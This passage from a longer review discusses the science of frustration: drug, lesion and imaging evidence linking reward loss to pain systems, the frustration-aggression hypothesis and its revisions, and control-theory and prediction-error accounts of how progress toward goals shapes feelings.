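The first evidence for a connection came from behaviour. Rats that unexpectedly find a goal box empty learn to jump out of it faster than rats that have always or never found food there. A cue for surprising nonreward also makes rats startle more at a loud noise, as a cue for electric shock does. In 1964 Brown and Wagner gave some rats food on only some training trials, and others food on every trial but with an occasional shock. Both kinds of training made rats persist longer when the food stopped and when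 every trial brought a shock. Learning to tolerate either fear or frustration therefore helped with the other, which suggests that the two are related.

### Opioids and a weaker sugar solution

Morphine relieves pain by acting on opioid receptors, which also respond to the body's own opioids. In 1987 Rowan and Flaherty gave rats one of six doses of morphine before their second session with a weakened sugar solution. Doses of 2, 4 and 8 milligrams per kilogram reduced negative contrast slightly but reliably. Naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors, blocked this effect. In later experiments, naloxone alone enlarged the contrast and slowed recovery, which suggests that a rat's own opioids normally reduce its reaction to the loss.

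Opioids also affect appetite, so morphine might only have made the rats keener to drink. The three effective doses did not change how much of the same solution the unshifted controls drank. This is good evidence against an appetite effect, but it isn't conclusive, because the controls may already have been drinking about as much as they wanted, which would hide an increase in appetite.

Drugs that act on a single type of opioid receptor provide better evidence. DPDPE, which activates delta receptors, reduced contrast in the first session with the weak solution but not in the second. Naltrindole, which blocks the same receptors, increased contrast, again only in the first session. A general change in appetite should have affected both sessions.

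The evidence on kappa opioid receptors is harder to interpret. Papini and colleagues suggested that these receptors intensify anticipatory frustration, because a drug that activates them slowed recovery when rats received it after the first session. But *Cuando la pérdida duele* ("When loss hurts"; Torres Bares, Morillo-Rivero and Papini, 2021) reports that the same drug reduced contrast when rats received it before the second session. The drug may therefore strengthen the memory of a loss without making the loss itself more aversive.

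### Why the timing of a drug matters

Benzodiazepines are sedatives that reduce anxiety. Rats drink less than the controls in both the first and second sessions after the downshift, but in several experiments benzodiazepines reduced this contrast only in the second. In Amsel's theory, the rat experiences primary frustration in the first session. By the second it also anticipates frustration, so the drinking tube both attracts and repels it. Benzodiazepines may weaken the tendency to avoid the tube, which would reduce contrast only once the rat anticipates frustration.

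Amsel distinguished primary from anticipatory frustration using behaviour alone, so if a drug affects only one of them, that is independent evidence that they are different states. DPDPE's opposite timing strengthens the case, because a single state that faded over time wouldn't explain why each drug works in a different session.

The boundary between the sessions is less sharp than it first seemed, however. *Hypoalgesia Induced by Reward Devaluation in Rats* cites an experiment in which the first session lasted ten minutes instead of five, and the benzodiazepine chlordiazepoxide began to work in the later part of that session. This fits Amsel's theory if a rat can learn to anticipate frustration within a few bouts of drinking. Early experimenters also found that corticosterone, a stress hormone, rose only after the second session, but a later experiment with a different procedure found a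 rise after both. Corticosterone is therefore poor evidence that stress begins only with the conflict.

Benzodiazepines do not always reduce contrast, either. In *Psychopharmacological characterisation of the successive negative contrast effect in rats*, Phelps, Mitchell and colleagues (2015) trained two groups of 12 rats to poke their noses into a hole for four food pellets, and once a week gave them one pellet instead. Diazepam, a benzodiazepine, reduced the slowing caused by the smaller reward in one group but had no significant effect in the other. Buspirone, a different type of anti-anxiety drug, had no specific effect on the reaction. Amphetamine, which raises dopamine, weakened it, and a drug that blocks dopamine receptors strengthened it. The rats received the smaller reward many times, and each rat's performance was compared with its own on four-pellet days, so the experiment isn't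 a direct test of the difference between the first two sessions. It suggests, though, that drug results from drinking experiments may not apply to every kind of downshift.

Corticosterone also seems to affect rats' memory of a loss. Rats injected with it immediately after the first session with the weak solution recovered more slowly over the next four days. An injection three hours after the session had no effect on recovery. The later injection was closer to the next day's session, so leftover hormone in the blood can't easily explain the result. More likely, corticosterone strengthened a memory that was still forming.

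Another experiment connects these drugs to persistence. Rats that receive strong sugar solution in some sessions and plain water in others later show less contrast when the sugar becomes weaker. Giving them chlordiazepoxide or DPDPE before each water session removes this protection. Papini and colleagues compare the protection to a tolerance for pain, which a rat could build up only through the aversive experience. But benzodiazepines such as chlordiazepoxide also impair memory, so the rats given that drug may have lost the protection because they learned less from the water sessions.

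Rats also seek out such drugs after a downshift. They show a stronger preference for alcohol or chlordiazepoxide over water, and this preference can outlast the contrast in how much sugar solution they drink. The simplest interpretation is that the drugs relieve an unpleasant state, although Green and colleagues note that frustration might instead make rats look for stimulation.

### How pain and loss affect each other

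If pain and loss share brain systems, each should change the reaction to the other. To test whether pain changes the reaction to loss, experimenters have injected formalin, an irritant that causes lasting pain, into a rat's hind paw before a downshift. The injection made rats suppress their drinking more than usual after a switch from 32% to 4% sucrose. It also produced contrast after a switch from 16% to 4%, a drop that is usually too small to cause it.

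*Hypoalgesia Induced by Reward Devaluation in Rats* tested whether a reward downshift changes sensitivity to pain. After the downshift, experimenters pressed filaments of increasing stiffness against a hind paw in one group of rats and shone a hot beam on the paw in another. Five minutes after either the first or the second session with the weak solution, downshifted rats tolerated a stiffer filament or took longer to pull the paw away from the heat than unshifted controls did. The difference was still present five hours after the second session. In the filament experiment, contrast had disappeared by the second session, so normal drinking didn't mean that the rats had fully recovered.

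If a loss causes the brain to release its own opioids, those opioids should also dull the pain from a paw, which could explain why a pain-like loss makes physical pain weaker. The experiment didn't test this by blocking opioid receptors. These interactions also aren't specific to pain and loss, since restraint adds to the effect of a downshift and changes a rat's sensitivity to pain. The results could therefore mean that pain and frustration both engage a general stress response.

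### Damaging or silencing parts of the brain

The amygdala, a cluster of cell groups deep in each temporal lobe, is important for learned fear. Green and colleagues describe several experiments that link it to drinking contrast. Researchers disrupted contrast by silencing the central amygdala, in one experiment with a local anaesthetic and in another with a chemogenetic method, in which a virus gives cells an artificial receptor that a drug can then activate. Permanent damage to the basolateral amygdala, a neighbouring group of cells, also disrupted contrast. The benzodiazepine diazepam reduced contrast when infused into the amygdala but not the hippocampus, which suggests that benzodiazepines reduce contrast by acting in the amygdala.

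The role of the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the front of the brain that helps turn motivation into action, is less clear. Activating its cells made rats reduce their drinking more after a downshift, but inhibiting the cells had no detectable effect. In earlier experiments, damage to the accumbens reduced contrast in a runway but not in drinking. The accumbens can therefore influence the reaction to a weaker solution, but the reaction doesn't seem to depend on it.

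Torres Bares and colleagues report that damage to the anterior cingulate cortex delays a rat's recovery from a downshift but leaves its initial reaction intact. The region seems to make pain unpleasant, but if it did the same for loss, the damage should weaken that initial reaction. The finding fits better with the idea that the region helps the animal adjust. Damage to the insula, a region folded into the side of the brain, eliminates contrast. But the insula also processes taste, so a rat without it may fail to notice how much the sugar has changed.

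### Scans, exclusion and a gene

Researchers have found activity in some of the same regions in people. In a 2005 experiment by Abler and colleagues, participants pressed a button for money, and some correct presses unexpectedly earned nothing. When this happened, activity rose in the right insula, the anterior cingulate and part of the prefrontal cortex. Meta-analyses cited by Green and colleagues confirm that when rewards are omitted, activity is higher in the insula and in the anterior and middle cingulate, and lower in the ventral striatum, which includes the accumbens.

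Blocking the way to a reward produces a somewhat different pattern of brain activity. In 2014 Yu and colleagues had people respond to a series of arrows to earn £2 or 20p, and blocked them if they were too slow or made a mistake. The closer they had come to the money, the more activity the block produced in the amygdala, the insula, the anterior cingulate and the periaqueductal grey, a midbrain region that helps produce defensive reactions and control pain. But in another experiment, where buttons sometimes failed during a card-guessing game, the main result was less activity in several regions involved in control and reward. Obstruction alone therefore doesn't reliably produce a pattern that resembles pain.

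Social exclusion is the best-known case of possible overlap with pain. In the Cyberball experiment of 2003, participants thought they were tossing a ball on a screen with two other people, but a program controlled both players and stopped sending the participant the ball after several throws. Activity in the anterior cingulate then rose, and was higher in people who reported more distress. Exclusion counts as a reward downshift if people expect to keep receiving the ball, but it also threatens their sense of belonging, so it involves more than frustration.

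If the same brain systems produce physical pain and the pain of exclusion, a painkiller should ease both. Stumpp, Jauch and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of an open-label placebo intervention on reactions to social exclusion*, describe two experiments with acetaminophen (paracetamol). In the first, people who took it daily for three weeks reported hurt feelings less often. In the second, the drug reduced activity in the cingulate during Cyberball, a game that can exclude the player, but people who had taken it reported just as much distress as those on a placebo. Stumpp and colleagues then gave some of their own 74 participants a pill and told them it was a placebo. Among participants whom the game excluded, the pill reduced hurt feelings considerably. The experimenters had also told them that the pill was expected to help, so relief from a pain remedy is weak evidence that the two kinds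 of pain share brain systems.

More generally, overlap on a brain scan doesn't show that two processes use the same cells, because each point on the scan averages the activity of a great many cells. Activity in the cingulate is especially ambiguous, because this region also responds when people have to choose between competing responses or make a mental effort. *Social pain and the brain* (Eisenberger, 2015) defends the overlap between physical and social pain but acknowledges that other researchers dispute it.

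Defenders have two replies. The first is that conflict and effort are themselves unpleasant, so a region that responds to them may be responding to the unpleasantness. In a task where people had to withhold responses, differences in how frustrated they felt explained a significant part of the variation in cingulate activity after their errors. The second is that drugs and brain damage change how rats react to a loss, so the case doesn't depend on scans. This reply is stronger, but it supports a role for the amygdala and opioids more than one for the cingulate.

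A genetic study tried to link opioids directly to frustration in people. Some people carry a variant of the gene for the mu-opioid receptor, the main target of morphine, that reduces the number of these receptors. *Variation of the human mu-opioid receptor (OPRM1) gene predicts vulnerability to frustration* (Daniel, Rushing and Tapia Menchaca, 2020) compared 23 students who carried the variant with 35 who did not. The students earned 32 points for each tap on a target in the first ten trials, then 4 points per tap in the next eight. They then tried up to 20 word puzzles like those websites use to exclude bots, but the experimenters had made these puzzles impossible to pass. Finally, they held a hand in ice water.

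Carriers attempted an average of 12.9 puzzles, compared with 16.9 for the others, and rated the ice water as more painful, though they kept their hands in it for about as long. The evidence from the downshift is weaker. The groups didn't differ significantly over all eight trials after the points fell. Daniel and colleagues found a difference only when they compared the second of these trials with the last. Between those two trials, the others increased their tapping by about 8.5 taps and carriers by 1.5. Everyone experienced the downshift, so there was no control group to show how tapping would have changed without it. Daniel and colleagues call the findings preliminary and cite later work in which variation in the same gene did not explain how quickly rats recovered.

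### The hypothesis that frustration evolved from pain

Papini explains the parallels by proposing that frustration evolved from the mechanisms of pain and fear. Goldfish can learn to avoid an unpleasant event with only one trial a day, so they must remember it from one day to the next. This learning depends on a brain region that corresponds to the mammalian amygdala. Yet goldfish show no contrast when a reward shrinks. Papini infers that the fear circuit evolved first, and that some of its genes were later duplicated in early mammals or their ancestors, with the copies taking on a new role in reactions to loss. This role may later have extended to reactions to separation and social exclusion.

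The goldfish are also a problem for Gray's original hypothesis. If fear and anticipatory frustration used exactly the same circuit, an animal with one should have the other. Papini and colleagues accept this and describe the evidence for a single circuit as "incomplete at best". They equate physical and psychological pain to guide research, and they expect differences between them to emerge.

The evolutionary account depends on frustration being absent outside mammals, but the contrast in starlings and the aggression of unrewarded pigeons make this uncertain. There is also a simpler explanation. Pain and loss are both stressful and both require an animal to stop what it is doing, so evolution may have connected each of them separately to the same stress hormones and the amygdala. The effects of restraint fit this explanation equally well. The opioid results somewhat favour Papini's account,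 but opioids affect reward and stress as well as pain. A better test would be to find cells that respond to the unpleasantness of both an injury and a lost reward, but not to other stressors, and then silence them.

### Is an aversive system required?

On one view, a system cannot be frustrated unless it has something that functions like the pain system. Morphine and benzodiazepines reduce rats' reaction to being switched from a strong solution to a weaker one, at doses that don't change how much unshifted controls drink. The drugged rats presumably still remember the strong solution and can taste the difference, so memory and comparison alone don't produce the full reaction.

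The other position is that the pain system is only the mechanism mammals happen to use. Ants stop drinking after a downshift, but no one has shown that their reaction depends on anything like the mammalian pain system. Pigeons and rats both become persistent after unreliable rewards, but Papini, Penagos-Corzo and Pérez-Acosta (2019), in *Avian Emotions*, report that nicotine strengthens this effect in rats and eliminates it in pigeons. Loss and pain can interact even in software, without opioids. *Simple Aesthetic Sense and Addiction Emerge in Neural Relations of Cost-Benefit Decision* describes a simulated foraging animal for which withdrawal from a rewarding drug makes a painful stimulus more aversive, whereas rats become less sensitive to pain after a loss.

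The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because "aversive system" can mean a role or a mechanism. The drug experiments are good evidence that an aversive reaction plays a causal role in rats, and Amsel's theory requires a reaction with that role in any system it covers. The experiments don't show that the reaction must involve opioids, corticosterone or an amygdala. The link to physical pain is the hardest case. If Papini is right, the link exists because evolution modified an existing system, and a system with a different history could react aversively to lost rewards without reacting to injury. Anyone who denies that such a system could be frustrated would have to explain what the capacity for physical pain adds to the reaction to a loss.

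## From blocked goals to aggression

Painful shocks make rats attack each other, and animals that have just lost an expected reward sometimes attack too. In their 1939 book *Frustration and aggression*, Dollard, Sears and three colleagues at Yale University tried to explain all human aggression as a reaction of this kind. They claimed that frustration always leads to some form of aggression, and that aggression never occurs without frustration.

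They defined frustration as interference with a "goal response", the act that completes a sequence of behaviour and brings the reward. If someone walks to a café, orders lunch and eats it, eating is the goal response, and a locked café door is a frustration. They defined aggression as an act whose goal response is injury to another organism or to a substitute for one. Neither definition includes a feeling. In Green and colleagues' preferred terms, frustration here means the reward downshift, not the reaction to it.

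The hypothesis also predicted how strong the urge to aggress, or "instigation", would be. According to van der Dennen's *Frustration and Aggression (F-A) Theory*, the instigation should be stronger the more rewarding the blocked response would have been, the more completely it is blocked, and the more frustrations the person has had. Small frustrations should add up, so that a trivial one can set off an outburst. Expecting punishment will inhibit open aggression, but the instigation will remain and may be directed at another target. An employee afraid to shout at a manager might shout at a colleague instead, and the more closely the employee associates the colleague with the manager, the more likely this is. Any aggressive act, even against a substitute target, should reduce the instigation, an effect called catharsis.

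Van der Dennen objects that small frustrations can add up only if each has a lasting effect, and the 1939 book did not establish how long these effects last. If they last indefinitely, everyone accumulates aggression from ordinary annoyances, and the theory becomes hard to distinguish from the idea of an aggressive instinct. *Seeking solace, not catharsis* (Seetahul and Greitemeyer, 2024) found that frustration made people less inclined to play violent video games, which is evidence against the idea that frustrated people seek catharsis by playing them. The study did not test whether playing such a game would have calmed them.

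### Aggression as one response among several

The Yale group soon withdrew the claim that frustration always leads to aggression. Miller, Sears and colleagues (1941), in *The Frustration-Aggression Hypothesis*, proposed instead that frustration instigates several kinds of response, including aggression. They kept as a working hypothesis the claim that aggression always presupposes frustration.

In the revised version, the instigations form a hierarchy, and the strongest determines what the person does first. If that response fails, it weakens through extinction and another takes its place. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person at a jammed door has a tendency of 10 to push, 7 to call for help and 4 to kick the door, and that each time a response fails, its tendency halves. The person pushes, calls for help, pushes again and then kicks, because the tendency to push has fallen to 2.5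 and the tendency to call for help to 3.5. If the call for help had worked, the person would not have kicked. If failure could never reduce the tendency to push below 5, the person would keep pushing forever. Miller and colleagues accepted that aggression might not always become dominant, since this depends on quantities that nobody had measured.

The tendency to kick never grows in this example. Attacks may therefore come late in a series of failures because no alternatives are left, even though the prediction error shrinks with each failure.

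The revision made the hypothesis more plausible but harder to refute. Grimm (2008), in *Frustration Aggression Theory*, notes that its defenders can always attribute a lack of aggression to inhibition. Miller and colleagues had suggested two ways to detect an inhibited instigation. An experimenter could reduce the person's fear of punishment and see whether aggression appears, or could add a second frustration too weak to cause aggression alone. If the person then attacks, some instigation must have remained from the first frustration. These tests are reasonable, but if a person shows no aggression under either, they can't determine whether the instigation is inhibited or absent. The psychologist Albert Bandura reviewed the evidence in 1969 and concluded that most people respond to an obstacle by working harder to overcome it.

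### Negative affect as the missing step

Leonard Berkowitz proposed a different revision in *Frustration-aggression hypothesis*. He argued that a blocked goal produces aggressive inclinations only to the degree that it arouses negative affect, an unpleasant emotional state. On this view, someone who doesn't mind missing lunch will not feel aggressive when the café is closed. In *On the Construction of the Anger Experience*, Berkowitz and Heimer argue that negative affect leads directly to a primitive form of anger and an inclination to attack, along with other feelings and tendencies.

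Berkowitz's theory, like Amsel's, also requires a system to have an aversive reaction. It treats frustration as only one of many causes of aggression, because anything unpleasant enough should have the same effect. Rats attack each other after a painful shock, intense heat or a physical blow, none of which needs to interrupt a goal response. Berkowitz's theory predicts these attacks, which are hard to reconcile with the claim that aggression always presupposes frustration. Penn State's textbook chapter *Anger* reports that negative affect predicts people's anger better than goal obstruction does, and that people are less angry after a frustration if they also experience positive emotions.

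Critics have argued since the 1940s that a blocked goal makes people aggressive only when the obstruction is also a threat or an attack. After his own experiments, Arnold Buss called frustration "at best a weak determiner of aggression". Many studies have found that people are more hostile when they think someone blocked them arbitrarily or on purpose, and a reasonable explanation afterwards can reduce retaliation. Berkowitz replied that such judgements matter partly because they change how unpleasant the obstruction is, and that a frustration can create aggressive inclinations even if it is neither arbitrary nor personal.

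Dill and Anderson tested this reply in *Effects of frustration justification on hostile aggression* (1995). An experimenter taught people to fold an origami bird but went too fast, and a confederate posing as another participant asked him to slow down. In the control group, he apologised and slowed down. In a second group he refused because a supervisor needed the room, and in a third because he wanted to leave for personal reasons. The participants then rated the research staff, believing that bad ratings could cost the staff money. Ratings were highest in the control group, lower when the experimenter blamed the supervisor, and lowest when his reason was selfish, which suggests that even justified frustration produces some aggression. But low ratings of ability may simply have been accurate, since a teacher who rushes is a worse teacher, so the ratings of likeability are somewhat better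 evidence.

An earlier experiment by Berkowitz separated the internal reaction from the behaviour. Legitimate and illegitimate frustrations raised heart rates by similar amounts above those of people who had completed their task. But the people with an illegitimate frustration were harsher toward an innocent partner afterwards. A good excuse may therefore restrain aggression without removing the internal reaction behind it.

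Anger can also occur when no one is to blame. Harmon-Jones, Harmon-Jones and Summerell (2017), in *On the Importance of Both Dimensional and Discrete Models of Emotion*, cite evidence that people become angry when they fail at a task, and that infants as young as two months make angry faces when a reward they have learned to produce stops coming. They treat anger as a state that promotes approach, which would help someone trying to recover a lost goal.

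### Humiliation or surprise?

Kruglanski, Ellenberg and colleagues offer a newer version of the objection in *Frustration-aggression hypothesis reconsidered* (2023). They argue that people need to feel that they matter, and that aggression is a primitive way to restore this sense of significance. Frustration should therefore cause aggression to the extent that the blocked goal serves the need for significance, unless the person finds another way to satisfy it. In an essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Kruglanski observes that experimenters who provoked aggression had typically also insulted or humiliated their participants. By contrast, people do not become aggressive when a bus marked "out of service" passes their stop.

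Surprise could also explain this example. People who see the sign know the bus was never going to pick them up, so it violates their expectations less than a bus that is in service and drives past. Grimm cites a 1977 work by Robert Baron, which found that blocked goals cause aggression only if the obstruction is unexpected. Arbitrary treatment may be more provoking partly because people don't expect it. An experiment would have to vary surprise and humiliation separately to tell which matters.

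The new evidence for the theory varies in quality. One analysis found that reviews of coffee shops and hotels gave fewer stars if they contained words such as "humiliation" or "insult". People who felt insulted had an obvious reason to give a bad review, so this is weak evidence about aggression. Resta and colleagues, in *Ambition‐driven aggression in response to significance‐threatening frustration*, report more direct evidence. Among 413 participants, frustrations that reduced significance led to more aggressiveness than frustrations that did not, and the difference was larger in ambitious people. This result shows that a loss of significance can make frustration more provoking, which Berkowitz would also expect if humiliation is unpleasant.

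In meta-analyses and experiments, Maximilian Agostini found that people tend to direct their behaviour at the particular goal and source of their frustration, which casts doubt on the idea that frustration spills over onto any available target (University of Groningen, *Not personality, but context determines how people respond to frustration*, 2025). Context and social norms affected their reactions more than personality did.

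### Animals that attack after losing a reward

Animal experiments can test whether blocked goals lead to aggression when insults are unlikely to matter. In *Extinction-induced aggression*, Azrin, Hutchinson and Hake (1966) trained pigeons to peck a key for food, then alternated periods of food with periods of extinction, when pecking produced none. A second pigeon was nearby. When the food stopped, the trained birds attacked their neighbour, and some also attacked a stuffed pigeon. They spent more time attacking if they had received more food deliveries beforehand, and less as time passed since the last delivery.

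The researchers ruled out several explanations. Pigeons reared alone also attacked, so they had not learned to attack by competing for food. Accidental rewards had not taught them to attack either. Birds that had eaten their fill beforehand attacked less. The sight and sound of food being delivered had no such effect unless the birds ate the food.

The pigeons also attacked when they had not needed to peck for the food. This fits the 1939 definition only if eating itself was the interrupted goal response. They attacked even when a signal announced the extinction period, so the missing food was not always a surprise. However, the signal itself could have produced a negative prediction error by lowering the expected reward.

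Rats in a comparable experiment ran down parallel runways that held food on random trials. When the experimenter released them into a shared arena, they were four times as aggressive after trials without food as after trials with it. Atlantic salmon and rainbow trout also become more aggressive when food fails to follow a light that used to signal it. In 2014, Papini knew of no such evidence from fish. If salmon, like goldfish, show no negative contrast, then aggression after a lost reward does not depend on whatever produces contrast.

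The results from wild squirrels are harder to interpret. Researchers trained free-ranging fox squirrels to open a box for a piece of walnut, and after nine trials gave them the usual walnut, a piece of dried corn, an empty box or a locked one. The squirrels flicked their tails and bit the box more when it was locked. Squirrels also flick their tails and bite in fights, but biting a locked box might just be an attempt to open it. That can't explain why an animal would attack a neighbour that has no control over the food.

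Some rats become *less* aggressive after losing an expected reward. In *Surprising Nonreward Reduces Aggressive Behavior in Rats*, Mustaca, Martínez and Papini (2000) put male rats in pairs and identified the dominant member of each. Eight dominant rats drank a 32% sucrose solution for five minutes a day for seven days and then found only water, while seven others had water throughout. Immediately afterwards, the experimenters put each rat's submissive partner in the box for five minutes. The rats that had lost the sucrose spent 7.9% of this time attacking, compared with 42.8% for the others. A repeat with five rats in each group gave similar results. No other recorded behaviour explained the difference.

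However, the control rats had never drunk sucrose, so the sucrose itself might have made the other group calmer. Mustaca and colleagues suggest giving the controls sucrose in a different place to rule this out. An experiment in *Respuestas agonísticas en ratas sometidas a frustración* (Mustaca and Martínez, 2000) has a better control, because both groups drank sucrose. Rats switched from 32% to 2% sucrose were more likely to be attacked by rats that had always had 2% than to attack them.

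Green and colleagues suggest that the direction of the effect may depend on whether the animals had to work for the reward, or on whether they lost it once or many times. The pigeon results count somewhat against the first explanation, because the pigeons attacked even when the food was free. The second fits better, since the pigeons and the rats in the parallel runways lost food repeatedly, whereas the dominant rats lost sucrose only a few times. Nobody has tested this by varying the number of losses within a single experiment.

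### What brain scans add

Dugré and Potvin looked for brain regions involved in both frustration and retaliation in *Neural bases of Frustration-Aggression Theory* (2021). They combined 68 imaging experiments on unexpected nonreward (1,801 participants) with 42 in which people could punish another player who had provoked them (1,285 participants). In both kinds of experiment, activity increased in the insula and neighbouring frontal cortex on both sides of the brain, and in a region near the midline that includes part of the cingulate cortex. Nonreward also activated the amygdala and the periaqueductal grey, but only under a looser statistical threshold that does not correct for testing many brain locations.

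Dugré and Potvin defined frustration broadly enough to include unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. An unfair offer is already a provocation by another person, so including it could create some of the overlap between frustration and retaliation. This is less of a worry because they compared unfair offers with ordinary nonreward and found a difference in only one small region. But the analysis combined separate experiments, so it can't show that frustration caused anyone to retaliate. Brain stimulation gives more direct evidence that one region plays a causal role. Green and colleagues describe an experiment in which people tried to solve impossible number sequences, and stimulating the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex made them more aggressive afterwards.

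In *The neural signature of escalating frustration in humans*, Yu and colleagues reported more forceful button presses, a result that an independent group has since replicated. This is weaker evidence, because pressing harder might be a step toward aggression but is also a sensible response to a button that seems not to work.

### Does frustration require a way to attack?

The 1939 hypothesis applies to a system that is engaged in a goal response and can detect interference with that response. Berkowitz's revision adds negative affect, treated here as a functional component. To produce aggression, the system also needs a way to attack and a tendency to do so when things go badly.

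The evidence suggests that attack is a way some animals express frustration, not an essential part of frustration itself. Rats that show contrast after a switch to a weaker sugar solution can become less aggressive. If attack were essential, these rats would not be frustrated, yet much of the theory of frustration is based on them. The 1941 revision allows for this, because another response can be stronger than aggression.

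A defender of that revision could insist that the rats still have an instigation to attack but are inhibiting it. Testing this would require revealing the instigation, for example by adding a second, weaker frustration, as Miller and colleagues proposed. That test would be impossible for a system that has never had any means of attack. Its goals could still be blocked, and it could still react aversively, but positing a hidden urge to injure something would not help explain its behaviour.

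## Feelings as a measure of progress toward a goal

Slow traffic can be as frustrating as a closed road, even though it doesn't stop a driver from getting home. In 1990 the psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier proposed a theory that covers both cases. They argued that people continually monitor how fast they are approaching their goals, and that good and bad feelings come from comparing this speed with a standard.

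### Two feedback loops

Carver and Scheier drew on control theory, the study of how systems use feedback to keep a quantity close to a target, as a thermostat does with temperature. A feedback loop has a goal, an input that measures the current state, a comparison between the two, and an output that acts on any difference. Suppose a student has to write a 100-page thesis. She counts her pages, compares the count with 100, and keeps writing if it is lower. The new pages raise the next count, and the cycle repeats.

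This loop could guide the student's writing without any feeling. Carver and Scheier therefore added another loop, a progress monitor, that measures how fast the gap is closing. It compares that speed with a reference rate, the speed that counts as good enough. People feel good when they exceed the reference rate, bad when they fall short of it, and neither when they match it. *Control Processes and Affect* (Carver and Scheier, 1998) contrasts this approach with the common view that people feel good when they get what they want and bad when they don't.

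If d(t) is the gap at time t, the speed over the last T days is

v = (d(t − T) − d(t)) / T

and the simplest version of the theory is

affect = k(v − v_ref)

Here v_ref is the reference rate and k is a positive number that sets how strongly the person reacts. Suppose the student has cut her remaining pages from 15 to 10 in the last five days, so v is 1 page a day. If her reference rate is 2, her affect is −k. A second student with the same reference rate has just started and has gone from 100 remaining pages to 80 in five days, so his v is 4 and his affect is +2k. He should feel better than she does, even though he has eight times as much left to write. As *Are all feelings affective?* points out, a beginner can likewise feel good about a task she still does badly if she is improving faster than expected.

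The measured speed depends on the length of T. If the first student loses an hour to a computer crash, her speed over that hour is zero, but her speed over five days hardly changes. Anyone testing the theory therefore has to assume something about the period over which the monitor measures speed.

### Approach and avoidance

Carver and Scheier also proposed a loop for outcomes people want to avoid, such as failing a course. Its output widens the gap between the person's current state and the outcome instead of closing it. Both kinds of loop have a progress monitor, but they produce different feelings. Fast progress toward a goal brings eagerness or elation, while slow progress brings frustration, anger or sadness. Successfully avoiding an outcome brings relief, while failing to avoid it brings anxiety. Suppose two students each write one page a day when their reference rate is two. If one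 hopes to win a prize and the other is trying not to fail, the first should be frustrated and the second anxious.

The formula gives the size of a bad feeling but doesn't distinguish frustration from sadness. Carver attributes the difference to effort, which rises and then falls as people get further behind. When they are only somewhat behind, trying harder might still help, so they put in more effort and feel frustrated and angry. When they are so far behind that more effort seems useless, they try less and become sad, which may help them withdraw from the goal.

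This part of the theory conflicts with the view that a single system produces all negative feelings. Jeffrey Gray proposed that fear and frustration share a mechanism, a "behavioural inhibition system" that responds to signals of both punishment and missing reward by interrupting what an animal is doing and making it anxious. If that system produced all negative feelings, people's reactions to a lost reward should depend on how sensitive they are to threats, rather than on how strongly they are drawn to rewards, as Carver and Scheier's theory implies.

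Carver published three studies of this question in 2004, using questionnaires that measure the two sensitivities separately. In a laboratory experiment, he led people to expect a reward for doing well on a task and then withheld it. Those more sensitive to reward reported more sadness and frustration. In the other two studies, which dealt with imagined events and the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, people more sensitive to reward reported more anger.

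Carver's results fit better with the view of Harmon-Jones and colleagues that anger promotes approach than with the view that the inhibition system turns the loss of a reward into a feeling. If the inhibition system did this, people who are more sensitive to threat should also react more strongly to a lost reward. Still, Carver's correlations can't exclude the possibility that it does, and that people drawn to rewards react more strongly because they have more to lose.

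### Does speed affect how people feel?

Hsee and Abelson (1991) arrived at the speed hypothesis independently in *Velocity Relation*. Earlier researchers had found that satisfaction depends on how good an outcome is and how far it is from a reference level. Hsee and Abelson asked whether it also depends on how quickly the outcome changes. They had people compare imagined outcomes, such as rising from the 30th percentile of a class to the 70th in three weeks or in six. People preferred the faster rise. They also preferred improving to a good outcome over having it all along, even when the steady outcome was worth more in total. For example, they preferred a salary that started at $75,000 and grew by 5% a year to a constant $100,000.

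These were judgements about imagined events, and a rising salary need not involve any fixed goal. *The Relative Weighting of Position and Velocity in Satisfaction* reports a questionnaire study in which people gave more weight to speed when the question described an outcome as a change, or when they controlled the outcome themselves.

Lawrence, Carver and Scheier (2002), in *Velocity Toward Goal Attainment in Immediate Experience as a Determinant of Affect*, tested people's feelings during an actual task, which was ambiguous enough for the experimenters to invent the feedback. In the sixth and last block, they told everyone that half their answers were correct. According to the earlier feedback, some participants had started badly and improved to this level, some had started well and declined to it, and the rest had averaged about 50% throughout. Compared with the steady group, the improving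 group's mood rose and the declining group's mood fell.

The declining group felt worst even though it had the highest total score and the same final score as the other groups, so neither score can explain the result. The result also counts against the model that Vinckier and colleagues favoured, in which mood follows recent feedback with no expectation subtracted, because the average feedback would have been highest in the declining group.

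Studies of everyday goals also support this link, but their evidence is weaker. In 1993 Joachim Brunstein followed 88 students through a university term and measured their goals and well-being four times. Students who thought they were making more progress reported greater well-being at the time. *Velocity Explains the Links between Personality States and Affect* (2017) describes two studies in which people answered questions repeatedly during two weeks of daily life. Faster perceived progress was associated with better feelings. In both Brunstein's study and the 2017 paper, a good mood might have made people judge their progress more generously.

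Distance seems to matter as well. Chang, Johnson and Lord found in 2010 that speed predicted satisfaction even after they accounted for distance from the goal, and that fast progress partly made up for a large remaining distance. The simple formula leaves out distance, so it is at best incomplete.

### Speed or expectation?

Slow progress usually makes success less likely, so people might be reacting to their falling chances rather than to their speed. In Lawrence and colleagues' experiment, for instance, people who were improving could reasonably expect to do better in the next block.

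Beck, Scholer and Hughes (2017), in *Divergent effects of distance versus velocity disturbances on emotional experiences*, tried to separate the two explanations. In two experiments, 62 and 134 participants did simulated work for a $5 reward. Partway through, the experimenters either took away some of a participant's progress or slowed it, matching the two setbacks for their effect on the chance of earning the money. Both setbacks made participants more frustrated at first, but the effect lasted longer when their progress was slowed.

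Suppose a worker has to process 100 forms in 50 minutes and, working at 2 a minute, has done 50 after 25 minutes. She will end with 75 if she loses 25 finished forms and keeps her speed, or if she keeps all 50 but slows to 1 a minute. Measured against a fixed reference rate of 2 a minute, the lost forms cause one sharp drop in progress, after which her speed is normal again, while the slowdown leaves her 1 form a minute short until the end. If frustration depended only on the chance of success, the two setbacks should remain equally frustrating.

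The experiments don't exclude every explanation based on expectation. Participants may have judged their chances differently even though the experimenters had matched those chances. Reward prediction errors would also produce much the same pattern that Beck and colleagues found, because losing finished work causes one large negative error, while slow progress causes a small one at every step until expectations adjust.

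In prediction error theory, an agent that makes no progress on a step receives no reward and stays in the same state, so the error is δ = γV(s) − V(s). With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1, the error is about −0.035 when the agent is ten steps from the reward and −0.09 when it is one step away. The simple speed formula predicts the same feeling at both distances. The finding that people are more frustrated by an obstacle close to the reward favours prediction error theory, unless the reference rate rises near the goal.

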